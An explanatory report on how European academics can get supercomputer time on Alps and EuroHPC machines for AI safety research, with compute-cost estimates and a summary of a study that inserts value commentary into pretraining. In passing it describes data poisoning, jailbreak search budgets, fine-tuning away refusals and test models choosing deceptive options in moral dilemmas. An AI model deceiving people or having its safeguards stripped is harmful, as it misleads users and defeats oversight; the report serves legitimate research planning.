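# Public supercomputers and academic AI safety research in Europe: Alps, Apertus and EuroHPC

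## What a safety study needs: compute, models and permission

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways, and of what can prevent it. Many of its experiments concern large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. To run these experiments, academics need computing time, a model to work on, and permission from whoever controls them. The companies that build the best-known models have far more of all three than most universities do. But European governments have paid for several supercomputers that university researchers can apply to use. A Swiss project has used one of them to train a language model and has published nearly everything about it.

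### The machines and the model

Alps is the supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. Its main part has 2,688 nodes, or servers, each with four Nvidia GH200 chips, according to CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs*. Each of the 10,752 chips contains a graphics processor (GPU), the type of hardware used for nearly all AI training. CSCS inaugurated the machine in September 2024 and divides it into virtual clusters, so that weather forecasters and AI researchers can use the same hardware with different software setups.

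The Swiss AI Initiative uses part of that capacity for AI research. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, run the initiative through their joint Swiss National AI Institute. The initiative started in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU hours, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, and awards computing time to research projects through open calls. A GPU hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, and most grants of AI computing time are measured in this unit. Some centres count node hours instead; on Alps, one node hour equals four GPU hours.

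Apertus is the initiative's language model. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes the first version, which came in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Version 1.5, which CSCS (2026) announced on 24 July 2026, also takes in images and audio. Neither version is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said at the release that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports four million downloads, but also weaknesses on key tasks.

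The European Union and participating countries pool money for supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). Its *Leading the Way in European Supercomputing* lists 14 machines and 38 participating states, including Switzerland. It also lists 19 "AI factories", each of which combines an AI-optimised supercomputer with support services. One of the 14 machines, JUPITER in Germany, uses the same GH200 chips as Alps.

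### How training shapes a model

Training has two main stages. The first, pretraining, is by far the more expensive. In it, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Apertus was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any text it receives but is poor at conversation. Along the way, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment.

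Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and judgements about which of several answers is better. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage. Post-training also takes far less compute than pretraining. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Italian model that took roughly 235,000 GPU hours to pretrain and about 4,000 to post-train.

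A harmful tendency can enter a model at either stage, and one that enters early may persist through all later training. The direct way to find out is through a training-time intervention, which is a deliberate change to the training data, objective or procedure, made to study or improve safety. One example is data poisoning, in which someone places chosen text in the training data to change how the finished model behaves. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say that research on poisoning has often been limited because researchers could not carry out full training runs.

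### Three kinds of access

Researchers who train their own model control the training data, its order, and which checkpoints they keep. They can also train two models that differ in only one respect and compare them. The obstacle is compute. Permission to use it comes as an allocation, a fixed amount of computing time that a centre grants to a project for a fixed period.

Downloading an existing model avoids most of that cost. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data. Fewer models are fully open. These, including Apertus, also come with code, checkpoints and either the training data or the means to rebuild it. Permission is easy to get. The Apertus 1.5 weights carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the download page records the user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*,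 2026).

Researchers who have a model's weights on their own machine can inspect its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes text. Activations can reveal things that the output does not yet show. Xu and colleagues report that simple detectors trained on the 8B model's activations pick up a slide into endless repetition before it appears in the text. Researchers can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter, or in each part of the input, would alter the output. Training relies on gradients, and so do many attacks. Weights also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of new data. Any user can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals, so a safety test has to account for that too.

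API access means using a model on its owner's servers, where the user sees only inputs and outputs. This works better for some questions, such as how a commercial chatbot behaves in public use, because people use the model together with its hidden instructions, filters and monitoring. But the owner can change or withdraw the model during a study, and the terms of use restrict which tests a researcher may run. Open models can have APIs too. CSCS launched one for Apertus 1.5, open to its users and through them to Swiss academics. It saves them from having to run the model themselves, but they still need the weights to study its internals.

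Researchers who study attacks distinguish white-box attacks, which use the model's weights and internal signals, from black-box attacks, which use only its inputs and outputs.

| What the researcher wants to do | Own training run | Downloaded weights | API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the pretraining data | Yes | Can add text by continuing the training, cannot take any out | No |
| Compare checkpoints from different moments in training | Yes | Only if the developer publishes them | No |
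| Read internal activations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute gradients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune the model | Yes | Yes | Only if the owner offers it, and on the owner's terms |
| Test a deployed product with its safeguards | Only if the researchers deploy one | No, the weights come without the safeguards around them | Yes |

Public supercomputers matter most for the top row. Continued pretraining is a substantial but partial substitute for training from scratch. Apertus 1.5, for example, was made by training the first version on 2 trillion more tokens for the 70B model and 4 trillion more for the 8B. But nobody can use downloaded weights to find out how the model would have turned out had it never seen some part of its original data. More GPU hours don't help with the bottom row, because they don't give a university access to a company's safeguards.

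### What a training run costs

The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. For a model with N parameters and T training tokens, a simple rule gives it to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × T

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two. Working out how to change each parameter takes about twice as many, which adds four. As *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains, the rule works because large matrix multiplications account for most of the computation in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The same formula applies to fine-tuning on example conversations, where T is the number of tokens in the examples times the number of passes over them.

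For the larger Apertus model, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted in more detail and got 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% more, mostly because the rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. Their figure is about two-thirds of the 10²⁵ FLOPs that *EngGPT2* cites as the threshold at which EU regulation adds reporting duties for systemic risk.

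The main run took around 6 million GPU hours. Dividing the one figure by the other gives a conversion rate for Alps:

6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOPs ÷ 6 million GPU hours ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU hour

Measured speed gives the same estimate. On 4,096 GPUs, Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured 723 tokens per second per GPU, or 2.6 million tokens an hour. At 6 × 70 billion FLOPs per token, that is 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU-hour. The smaller model's 6,960 tokens per second give a similar figure of 1.2 × 10¹⁸.

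The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The 6 million GPU hours exclude failures, downtime, the loading of weights and the slow early weeks, so the figure is close to what one would calculate from the training speed alone. Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider 90 days on 4,096 GPUs a realistic plan with overheads included. That is 8.8 million GPU hours, which lowers the rate to about 0.76 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU hour. The rate was lower still for version 1.5, whose 70B model took 1.5 million GPU hours for 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 0.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU hour, partly because job startup, checkpointing and stalls reduced the sustained speed by about 30%.

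A project also needs compute beyond its main training runs. Xu and colleagues logged about 2 million GPU hours of production training for both sizes of version 1.5, compared with 9 million allocated over the whole project. Applicants for time on Alps would do well to treat 1.1 × 10¹⁸ as a ceiling, plan on half to two-thirds of it, and budget separately for trial runs and evaluation.

The Apertus rate also doesn't hold for other projects. On JUPITER, which has the same chip, the image models of brain tissue in *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) took 315,973 GPU hours for 9.4 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 0.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU hour, a quarter of the Apertus figure. *EngGPT2* reports 5.7 × 10²² FLOPs in about 250,000 GPU hours, mostly on Nvidia's older A100 chips, or 0.23 × 10¹⁸ per hour. A grant of 100,000 GPU hours can therefore provide very different amounts of training, depending on the chip and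 what the researchers run on it.

Most safety experiments need far less compute than training Apertus. Before the main run, its developers tested design choices on 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. By the formula, each such run takes 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 800 GPU hours at the ceiling rate. A poisoning study with one clean and one poisoned model of that size would need about 1,600 GPU hours, less than a three-thousandth of the 70B run. Fine-tuning takes even less, about four GPU hours for 10 million tokens on the 70B model.

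A job's total compute doesn't show how many GPUs it needs at once. In their scaling tests, Hernández-Cano and colleagues needed at least 32 GPUs to fit the training of the 70B model into memory. A laboratory with a single four-GPU server could have the four hours available and still be unable to run that job. Methods that adjust only a small share of the parameters partly avoid this problem.

### Two meanings of "frontier-scale attack"

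A frontier-scale attack is an attack study in which either the target model or the search budget is as large as those leading developers use. People conflate these two cases, but they require quite different resources.

A safety study of a large commercial model needs little compute of its own, because the model runs on the owner's servers and the researcher pays by the query. The researcher lacks permission to see the weights, which time on Alps does not provide. If the weights of a very large model are public, the problem is memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at the usual two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, while the four GPUs of an Alps node hold 384 gigabytes in total, so just loading the model takes six nodes.

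A large search, by contrast, requires GPU hours. The attacker may pick a modest target, such as an 8B model, and make as many attempts as a well-funded adversary could. Running a model without training it takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token, so a million attempts of 1,000 tokens each on an 8B model take 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. That would take about 15 GPU hours at the ceiling rate, and realistically several times as many, because generating text uses the chip less efficiently than training does. Even a small allocation is therefore enough for many millions of attempts.

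Results from an open model can't replace results from a commercial product. A very large search for attacks on Apertus 8B can show how quickly the success rate rises with the search budget, but it can't show whether a commercial product with filters would fail at the same budget. A few hundred queries to that product can prove it is breakable if one succeeds, but if none does, the researcher learns little, because a longer search might have succeeded.

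## Who gets time on Alps, and for what

If every GH200 chip in Alps ran continuously for a year, the machine would supply about 94 million GPU hours. Weather forecasters, chemists and astrophysicists want those hours as much as AI researchers do. The virtual cluster for training AI models is called Clariden. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe it as the main computing resource of the Swiss AI Initiative, with a large share of the four-GPU nodes. During the Apertus training, a second cluster, Bristen, handled data preparation and evaluation on older A100 chips. The clusters are separated only by labels in the management software, so CSCS staff can move nodes between them, and did so to finish Apertus on time.

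The Swiss AI Initiative planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU hours in 2026, according to its *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* (2026). That is 11% to 21% of what the GH200 chips could supply. Alps has no spare capacity to add to this. Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, said in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that Alps had been full practically from its first day and that demand was still high.

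### Small grants and large ones

The initiative awards small grants of up to 32,000 GPU hours, which last six months and which it reviews every month. Its large grants last a year and are aimed at projects that need more than 500,000 GPU hours. It opens a call for large grants twice a year.

The third large call closed in March 2026 and gave out 8.5 million hours, EPFL reports. One Apertus 70B run takes slightly more than that, including overheads. For the fourth call, which ran from 3 August to 14 September 2026, EPFL lists AI safety among nine topics of specific interest, which also include health, robotics and climate. EPFL had already requested safety proposals in its guidelines for the first call, in February 2025. The published terms don't reserve hours for any topic, so safety proposals compete with those on other topics on the same four criteria: scientific excellence, the team, the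 expected impact, and whether the work can be done in a year.

Two CSCS reviewers also check whether the code is ready and runs efficiently. Under the 2025 guidelines, applicants for large amounts of computing time were asked to show that their code already scaled on Alps's own chips. A successful project might get fewer hours than it requested, and was expected to use two-thirds of its allocation in the first six months. All of this favours groups that have already worked on the machine. A newcomer is probably better off applying for a small grant first, even if the real experiment is much bigger.

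### Applying from outside Switzerland

The initiative describes its calls as open to researchers "in Europe and beyond". *Open Call*, a notice from Swissnex, Switzerland's network for promoting its research abroad, also invites applications from institutions in and outside Europe. A professor in Tübingen or Paris who read only one of these descriptions would think they could simply apply.

Under the EPFL rules for the fourth call, the main applicant must work at a Swiss public university or research institution for the whole project, either as a professor or as a senior researcher with a PhD and at least two years of research experience. Co-applicants may come from public institutions abroad if they have a PhD and can carry out independent research. Companies and non-governmental organisations may join only as partners who neither request nor use computing time, so an independent AI safety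 non-profit cannot get its own allocation.

A group in Tübingen or Paris therefore needs a Swiss colleague to submit the proposal and lead the science, with the group joining as co-applicants. Small grants also need a participant from a Swiss academic institution. In 2025, the lead on a large grant had to come from the ETH Domain (ETH Zurich, EPFL and four federal research institutes). The choice of partners has since widened, but EPFL's overview of the initiative still mentions this condition, so a team led from Bern or Geneva should check that it is eligible before writing a proposal.

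Such partnerships are common. The Swiss AI Initiative's *All Projects* lists 17 funded projects with their academic leads. All 17 include someone at ETH Zurich or EPFL, and seven also include someone at a foreign university or institute, such as Jena, Hamburg, Munich, Cambridge or MIT. Nobody on the list is from Tübingen or France, but work with Tübingen funding has used Alps. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) acknowledges the Tübingen AI Center, a Swiss National Science Foundation award and two Alps projects.

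PhD students at foreign universities may also be able to get time on Alps. A notice on the job board ResearchersJob describes fellowships that bring them to EPFL for three to six months to work on the machine, if an EPFL researcher nominates them. Afterwards they can request up to 50,000 GPU hours to continue their work.

A foreign group without a Swiss partner can apply to CSCS directly if the whole team is at academic institutions, the lead is at least a postdoc, and the group can prove that its code makes good use of GPUs. Production projects receive 10,000 to 250,000 node hours, or 40,000 to 1 million GPU hours. The group first applies for preparatory access to port its code and measure how fast it runs. It then writes a proposal of up to ten pages, which goes through technical and scientific review. Allocations start each April and October. CSCS's *Deadlines for submission* lists 19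 October 2026 as the last day to apply for an April 2027 start, so a group that misses it will have to wait until October 2027.

CSCS offers its machine-learning platform only for proposals that the Swiss AI Initiative does not cover, and language-model safety is clearly one of the initiative's topics. A group in Paris could argue that the initiative doesn't cover its proposal because the group has no Swiss lead, but the published rules don't settle the question. The group could also ask for time on the general-purpose cluster, which has the same chips but software set up for simulations.

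The other direct routes are less useful to foreign safety researchers. CSCS reserves its own small projects, of up to 8,000 node hours, for the Swiss user community. CSCS's *CHRONOS Tier 0 Projects* describes an annual call that is open to foreign academics, but projects start at 1 million GPU hours and are expected to run highly parallel simulations.

### Projects between 32,000 and 500,000 hours

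Many safety experiments are too big for a small grant but much smaller than the projects the large calls are meant for. In 2025, the guidelines for the first call and EPFL's announcement of the second both explicitly allowed smaller requests. For the fourth call, EPFL says only that requests "can exceed" 500,000 hours, which sets no minimum, while the initiative labels the call on its own page as being for projects above that figure. A Swiss-led team that needs 100,000 hours can probably still apply, but it no longer has explicit permission to do so.

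CSCS production projects cover nearly the whole range in principle, but it is again unclear which proposals the initiative already covers. CSCS also does not allow a team to submit a proposal that it has already submitted to another computing programme, so the team has to choose one programme for each proposal.

### Conditions, money and engineers

The initiative expects its grants to produce open models, software or data, but this is not a firm requirement. Open science is one of seven criteria, and a proposal should match "several" of them. Under the first call's guidelines, a project might also have to clarify "how or if results will be open sourced". This leaves some room for a safety group that would rather not publish a working attack or a deliberately harmful model, though the guidelines have no specific rule for such cases. Grantees must submit a final report and acknowledge CSCS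 and the initiative.

Funding for staff has shrunk. In 2025 the Swiss AI Initiative had about 2 million Swiss francs for personnel, with a maximum of 1 million per project. Only ETH Domain institutions could receive it, and they had to provide 50% matching funds. For the September 2026 deadline, the initiative offers up to 200,000 francs per project, and only in exceptional cases, according to its submission site. A foreign co-applicant will probably need another source of funding for salaries.

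Funded projects can also ask for help from the initiative's engineers, who have 48 person-months to divide among all the projects. That is not much, but it may matter more to a safety laboratory than extra computing hours would. Coles and colleagues report that one component of Apertus's design stopped the model from running with certain software versions. CSCS engineers wrote a replacement and then made it about 20% faster, which few academic safety groups could do themselves.

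### What a grant buys

The Apertus run achieved 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU hour. At that efficiency, a small grant of 32,000 GPU hours provides about 3.6 × 10²² FLOPs. Training an 8B model takes 6 × 8 billion FLOPs per token, so the grant covers roughly 750 billion tokens.

Very large jobs fall well short of that rate, as Apertus 1.5 did, but smaller ones can exceed it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026), a safety study run on Alps, trained a 3B model on 500 billion tokens in 6,300 GPU hours. By the same formula, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU hour, about a quarter more than Apertus achieved. The study used 160 GPUs, compared with up to 4,096 for Apertus, and its model was small enough not to need splitting across chips. The Apertus figure is therefore a ceiling for jobs like Apertus and a fair estimate for the much smaller ones that most safety researchers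 would run.

| Grant, in GPU hours | 8B model, tokens | 70B model, tokens | 3B models on 500 billion tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 (limit of a small grant) | 750 billion | 86 billion | 5 |
| 500,000 (the size large calls aim at) | 12 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 79 |
| 1 million (limit of a CSCS production project) | 23 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 158 |

The token counts assume Apertus-level efficiency, and the last column uses the cost that Minder and colleagues measured. The figures exclude trial runs, evaluation and data preparation.

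With 500,000 hours, a group could come close to repeating the pretraining of Apertus 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The same grant would train a 70B model on less than a tenth of the tokens used for Apertus 70B. The last column is usually the most relevant for safety research, because a controlled experiment needs several models, and they don't have to be large.

### Safety projects on the public record

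Two of the 17 projects on the initiative's list have safety in their titles. One is "COMPL-AI++: An Evaluation Framework for LLM Safety and Compliance", led by Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich. The other, led by Robert West at EPFL, has the subtitle "A Path Toward Safe AI via Student–Teacher Pretraining". At least four projects on the list are about medicine.

The count of two safety projects out of 17 is a poor measure of how much safety research Alps supports. The list gives no hours, so the two projects together might have received 2% of the time or 20%. It also omits dates and rejected proposals, so readers cannot tell whether reviewers turned safety work down or few people proposed any. The June 2026 version was too early to include projects from the third call, which were due to start in July according to Feedbagel's *Swiss AI Initiative Announces 3rd Large Project Call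 with 2026 Deadlines*, or any from the fourth. The third call's total of 8.5 million hours is not broken down by project.

Some projects also include safety work that their titles don't mention. The "Swiss LLM" project produced Apertus, and its team planted test data in the training text for later safety experiments. The first phase of the Swiss AI Initiative ran until September 2024 and used more than 10 million GPU hours. It had ten research lines, including one on human-AI alignment and another on security, privacy and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Neither of these two lines appears on the project list.

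Grantees must acknowledge the machine, so their papers are a second source. Besides the study by Minder and colleagues, which names project 41, at least two recent safety papers acknowledge the initiative for time on Alps. The 2025 paper with Tübingen funding names projects a07 and a130. *All-in-One* (2026), on attacks that involve changes to a language model, names project a0163. If those numbers run in sequence, the initiative has supported far more than 17 projects, and most of the rest are presumably small grants. But acknowledgements don't state hours either, and they don't show whether the work depended on Alps or only used it for a few evaluations. The 2025 paper, for instance, also acknowledges ETH's own Euler cluster.

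No publication seems to carry the name COMPL-AI++ so far. Its predecessor, *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), translated the broad requirements of the EU's AI Act into technical ones and assembled a matching set of tests for language models. Anyone can use the code under an Apache 2.0 licence. In March 2026 the COMPL-AI repository had no published releases and still listed the 2024 paper as the one to cite. COMPL-AI++ may be unfinished, or it may have come out under another title.

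### What came of the student–teacher project

West's project appears to have produced a substantial result, a study by Minder and colleagues that tests a proposal to build values into a model from the start of training. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) made that proposal, arguing that developers add values too late, when a model's abilities are already in place, and that this makes the values easy to dislodge. The project list has no ID numbers to match against those in the study, but West and three others named on the project co-wrote the study.

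The team wrote a "constitution" of 35 articles on topics like honesty, autonomy and harm. They then had an existing model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, comment on 51 million pretraining documents, about a tenth of the total. Each comment is a short first-person reflection on the text before it, citing articles where they apply. The team inserted each comment at a random point in its document, after the same marker that later opens the assistant's turns in conversation. The comments made up 0.55% of the training text.

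They trained five 3B models on the same documents and gave them identical post-training. Two were trained without comments, and one of these also learned nothing from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful. The other three were trained with the comments throughout pretraining, only in its final stage, or in both.

The timing of the comments in training had a large effect on the models' values. The team tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, and some dilemmas offered a risky option such as deceiving people. The model trained on the comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them late. The gap was only about 4 points between 1.7B models trained on 100 billion tokens, so a group that stopped at that size would have mostly missed the effect.

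Against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, the late comments worked as well as comments throughout, or slightly better. A preliminary post by Minder, Jiao and colleagues had found the model with comments throughout clearly ahead, but it was based on only the 1.7B models and five sets of attacks. The full study used eight sets, and the lead disappeared at both sizes. The resistance was also easily weakened in every model. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the success rate of one set of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, though mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented this.

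The central comparison required control over pretraining from the first token, but it used fairly little compute. Training the five 3B models took about 22,700 GPU hours, covering three full runs and two final stages that branched off from them. Writing the comments took another 13,000, twice as much as any single training run. The total is slightly more than one small grant, excluding the 1.7B models, post-training and evaluation. The choice of commenting model had the largest effect on compute. The team estimated that Kimi K2.5, a much bigger model, would need 1.7 million GPU hours for a planned set of documents twice as large.

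The result has weaknesses. The models were too small to answer multiple-choice questions reliably. On the constitution test, they picked whichever letter came first about 95% of the time, so the team compared the probabilities of the answers across different orderings. That measures a preference between fixed options, which is quite different from how a model would act when doing a task on its own. The classifier for harmful documents was also poor. When Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents with the worst possible score, it confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. The comparison is still valid because all the models had the same documents, but the comments were less about harmful text than intended.

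Minder and colleagues also caution that their findings hold for one configuration and one random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting values and other chance elements of training. A 19-point gap is large, but chance differences between training runs could account for some of it. The team has released its data, so another group could check this by reusing the comments and training the plain model and the comments-throughout model twice more each, with new seeds. The four runs would take about 25,000 GPU hours, at 6,300 each, which fits within a single small grant.

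## Who gets time on EuroHPC machines

A safety group in Paris or Tübingen needs a Swiss partner to lead its proposal for Alps, but it can apply directly to EuroHPC. EuroHPC, an EU body based in Luxembourg, shares the computing time on its machines with the countries that host them. It manages 35% of the capacity on the smaller machines and up to 50% on the larger ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Researchers pay nothing for time from EuroHPC's share.

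Each of the 19 AI factories offers a supercomputer and services such as data storage, training courses and help from engineers. EuroHPC has also selected 13 "antennas", which are national support centres without a new supercomputer of their own. Their users work remotely on a partner factory's machine.

The network was still incomplete in January 2026. *AI Factories Update* (2026), a set of EuroHPC JU slides from that month, lists three factories that relied on machines EuroHPC had already installed or was buying, including JUPITER. Six more were offering older machines while they waited for new ones, and the other ten were waiting for their first.

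EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) caps industrial AI at 30% of EuroHPC's share of computing time and AI for science at 25%. The machines running in January 2026 had 30,324 GPUs, which could supply about 266 million GPU hours a year. If EuroHPC controls 35% to 50% of that, the cap for AI in science is about 23 to 33 million GPU hours a year. That is more than the 10 to 20 million that the Swiss AI Initiative planned to distribute in 2026, but most of the chips are older than those in Alps, and researchers from every science and several dozen countries compete for the time.

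### The tracks for companies

Companies have three tracks of their own. The Czech National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) gives their sizes:

| Track | GPU hours | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Playground, for newcomers | 5,000 | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane, for experienced users | 10,000 to 50,000 | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |

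Playground and Fast Lane access to the EuroHPC AI Factories require only that the project is technically feasible. For Large Scale access, a panel also judges innovation and impact. Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, pay nothing, while other firms can buy time, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*.

University laboratories cannot use these tracks, but a small company whose business is testing AI models probably can, and it could get 50,000 GPU hours within a week.

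### The academic track, step by step

Academics apply through a track called AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects. It is open to scientists in EU member states and associated countries (those that have joined an EU research programme by treaty), whether or not a national or European programme funds them. Private research institutions are also eligible, so an independent AI safety non-profit has a plausible claim to time on EuroHPC machines, but not on Alps.

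An AI safety topic shouldn't disqualify a project from getting time on EuroHPC machines. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) focuses on "ethical Artificial Intelligence", machine learning and foundation models, including large language models. It doesn't mention safety by name, but a study of data poisoning in language models would fit.

The group then picks a machine. The call lists LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and MeluXina in Luxembourg. It does not list JUPITER, the only EuroHPC machine in general use with the same chips as Alps, so a group that wants JUPITER should plan to apply through one of the general scientific calls.

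Applicants can submit at any time, but reviewers only start work at a cut-off date. There are six in 2026, about two months apart, and the last is 11 December. The only later date on the call is a placeholder in 2033, so applicants for 2027 will have to wait for new dates.

Each proposal goes through a technical review and a scientific one. The scientific reviewers judge excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of implementation. EuroHPC then awards time in the order proposals arrived, which is unusual for a scientific grant. According to EuroHPC JU slides from November 2024, the previous call also awarded time in order of arrival, and two experts read each proposal but nobody ranked the results. Proposals that year needed at least 3 out of 5 on each criterion and at least 10 out of 15 overall, according to Chris Stylianou of EuroCC Cyprus.

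If those marks still apply, a safety proposal to EuroHPC only has to reach them, whereas on Alps it has to beat proposals from medicine and robotics. EuroHPC proposals also have to arrive early. Projects that already have EU research funding skip the evaluation and get priority, so a Horizon Europe grant that covers a group's safety work gives it a large advantage.

The bigger risk is that the machine is full. In 2024 supply seems to have been ample. Stylianou reports that the predecessor call had so far awarded about 1 million node hours, roughly what a single cut-off offered. By 2026, Leonardo and MeluXina were unavailable because of high demand, according to a notice in the copy of the current call on Granted AI's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*. EuroHPC has since removed the notice, but it still warns that some machines may be short of time and advises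 applicants to choose another.

Successful groups get access within a month of the cut-off, so even a group that has just missed one date should be at work in about three months. The grant lasts six months. (EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives 12 months, which was the length under the predecessor call.)

Six months is a short time to use a large grant, since using 90,000 node hours means keeping about 20 nodes busy day and night. A group that waits until the grant begins to prepare its training data will probably lose some of its hours.

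Grantees must acknowledge EuroHPC in their papers, contribute to its events and submit a report. EuroHPC says its free access is for open science with openly available results, so a group that wants to withhold a working attack should raise this before applying.

### How much training a grant buys

Grants on the academic track ranged from 20,000 to 90,000 node hours in late 2025, according to the National Competence Centre in HPC. With four GPUs per node, that is 80,000 to 360,000 GPU hours, the middle range in which the Alps rules are least clear. One successful team received 60,000 node hours on MeluXina for six months, according to team member vantuan5644 in *EuroHPC Compute Grant*.

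But an hour on these machines provides less training than an hour on Alps. Leonardo and MeluXina have Nvidia A100 chips, LUMI has AMD chips, and only MareNostrum 5 has Nvidia Hopper GPUs, as Alps does. The Apertus training run achieved 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU hour on Alps, while the run for the Italian model EngGPT2 achieved 0.23 × 10¹⁸, mostly on A100s.

The next table applies these two rates to the fixed grants that Stylianou lists for 2024. The amounts may have changed since, but they are specific to each machine. For LUMI, the table uses the A100 rate as a rough approximation.

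| Machine | Node hours per grant (2024) | GPU hours | 8B model, tokens | 3B models on 500 billion tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 2.9 trillion | 15 |
| Leonardo | 50,000 | 200,000 | 960 billion | 5 |
| LUMI | 35,000 | 140,000 | 670 billion | 3 |
| MeluXina | 25,000 | 100,000 | 480 billion | 2 |

The MareNostrum 5 estimate is optimistic because a university group would have to match the efficiency of the Apertus engineers to reach it. The other three estimates are probably pessimistic, because the EngGPT2 rate is only about a fifth of an A100's theoretical peak and a well-tuned run on a simpler model might double it. The choice of machine still matters more than the number of hours. The MareNostrum 5 grant has the second-fewest GPU hours in the table but allows three times as much training as the Leonardo grant.

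The safety study by Minder and colleagues, which added comments on values to the pretraining text, used about 22,700 GPU hours on Alps to train five 3B models. At the A100 rate, the same training would take about 140,000 GPU hours. That fits in the 2024 Leonardo grant but would use up the whole LUMI grant, leaving nothing for trial runs or evaluation. The table also leaves out any changes needed to make code written for Nvidia chips run well on LUMI's AMD chips.

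### The general scientific calls

AI researchers can also apply through EuroHPC's older calls, which are open to every science. Two of these are for preparation. Benchmark Access gives 200 to 2,500 node hours to test how well code runs, and Development Access gives 800 to 4,500 node hours over 6 to 12 months to develop it. Both have monthly cut-offs, and applications are reviewed only for technical feasibility and decided within two weeks.

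Development Access could support a small safety experiment as well as the programming for a large one. It provides at most 18,000 GPU hours. Training a 1.5B-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, the scale at which the Apertus team tested its design choices, takes about 3,900 GPU hours at the A100 rate. A group could train four such models, enough for a clean and a poisoned model with two random seeds each. Its proposal would have to present the experiment as developing a method, because EuroHPC intends the call for developing code and algorithms.

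Regular Access is for large projects and includes JUPITER. It has two cut-offs a year and a four-month review. The National Competence Centre in HPC lists 25,000 to 220,000 node hours (100,000 to 880,000 GPU hours) for a JUPITER project. Repeating the pretraining of Apertus 8B would take about 650,000 GPU hours at the efficiency of the main Apertus run, so Regular Access is the EuroHPC route for training a model of that kind from scratch. Extreme Scale Access offers up to 3 million node hours across the largest machines, but its review takes six months. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open* gives 19 October 2026 as the latest cut-off.

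AI researchers can therefore get more time than the two AI rows of the access policy allot. Those rows add up to at most 55% of EuroHPC's share, but a language-model project can also compete with climate models and molecular simulations for much of the rest. To do so, it needs to start about half a year earlier and go through a proper ranking of proposals.

### Whether Swiss institutions can apply

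Swiss universities can apply, although their position was uncertain for several years. Switzerland belonged to EuroHPC in 2019 and 2020 and helped to buy LUMI (Bamert 2025, *Digital Europe Programme now open to Switzerland*). It then lost its place in the EU programmes that membership depended on.

Which countries' researchers can apply for time on a EuroHPC machine now depends on when EuroHPC acquired it. For machines acquired before 2020, applicants may come from any country associated with Horizon 2020, the EU's former research programme, and EuroHPC JU lists Switzerland among these countries. For later machines, the country must be associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme. Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement on 10 November 2025 that associates Switzerland with both programmes retroactively from 1 January 2025, according to *Horizon package 2021–2027* from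 SERI, the Swiss government's secretariat for research. EuroHPC also lists Switzerland as a participating state again.

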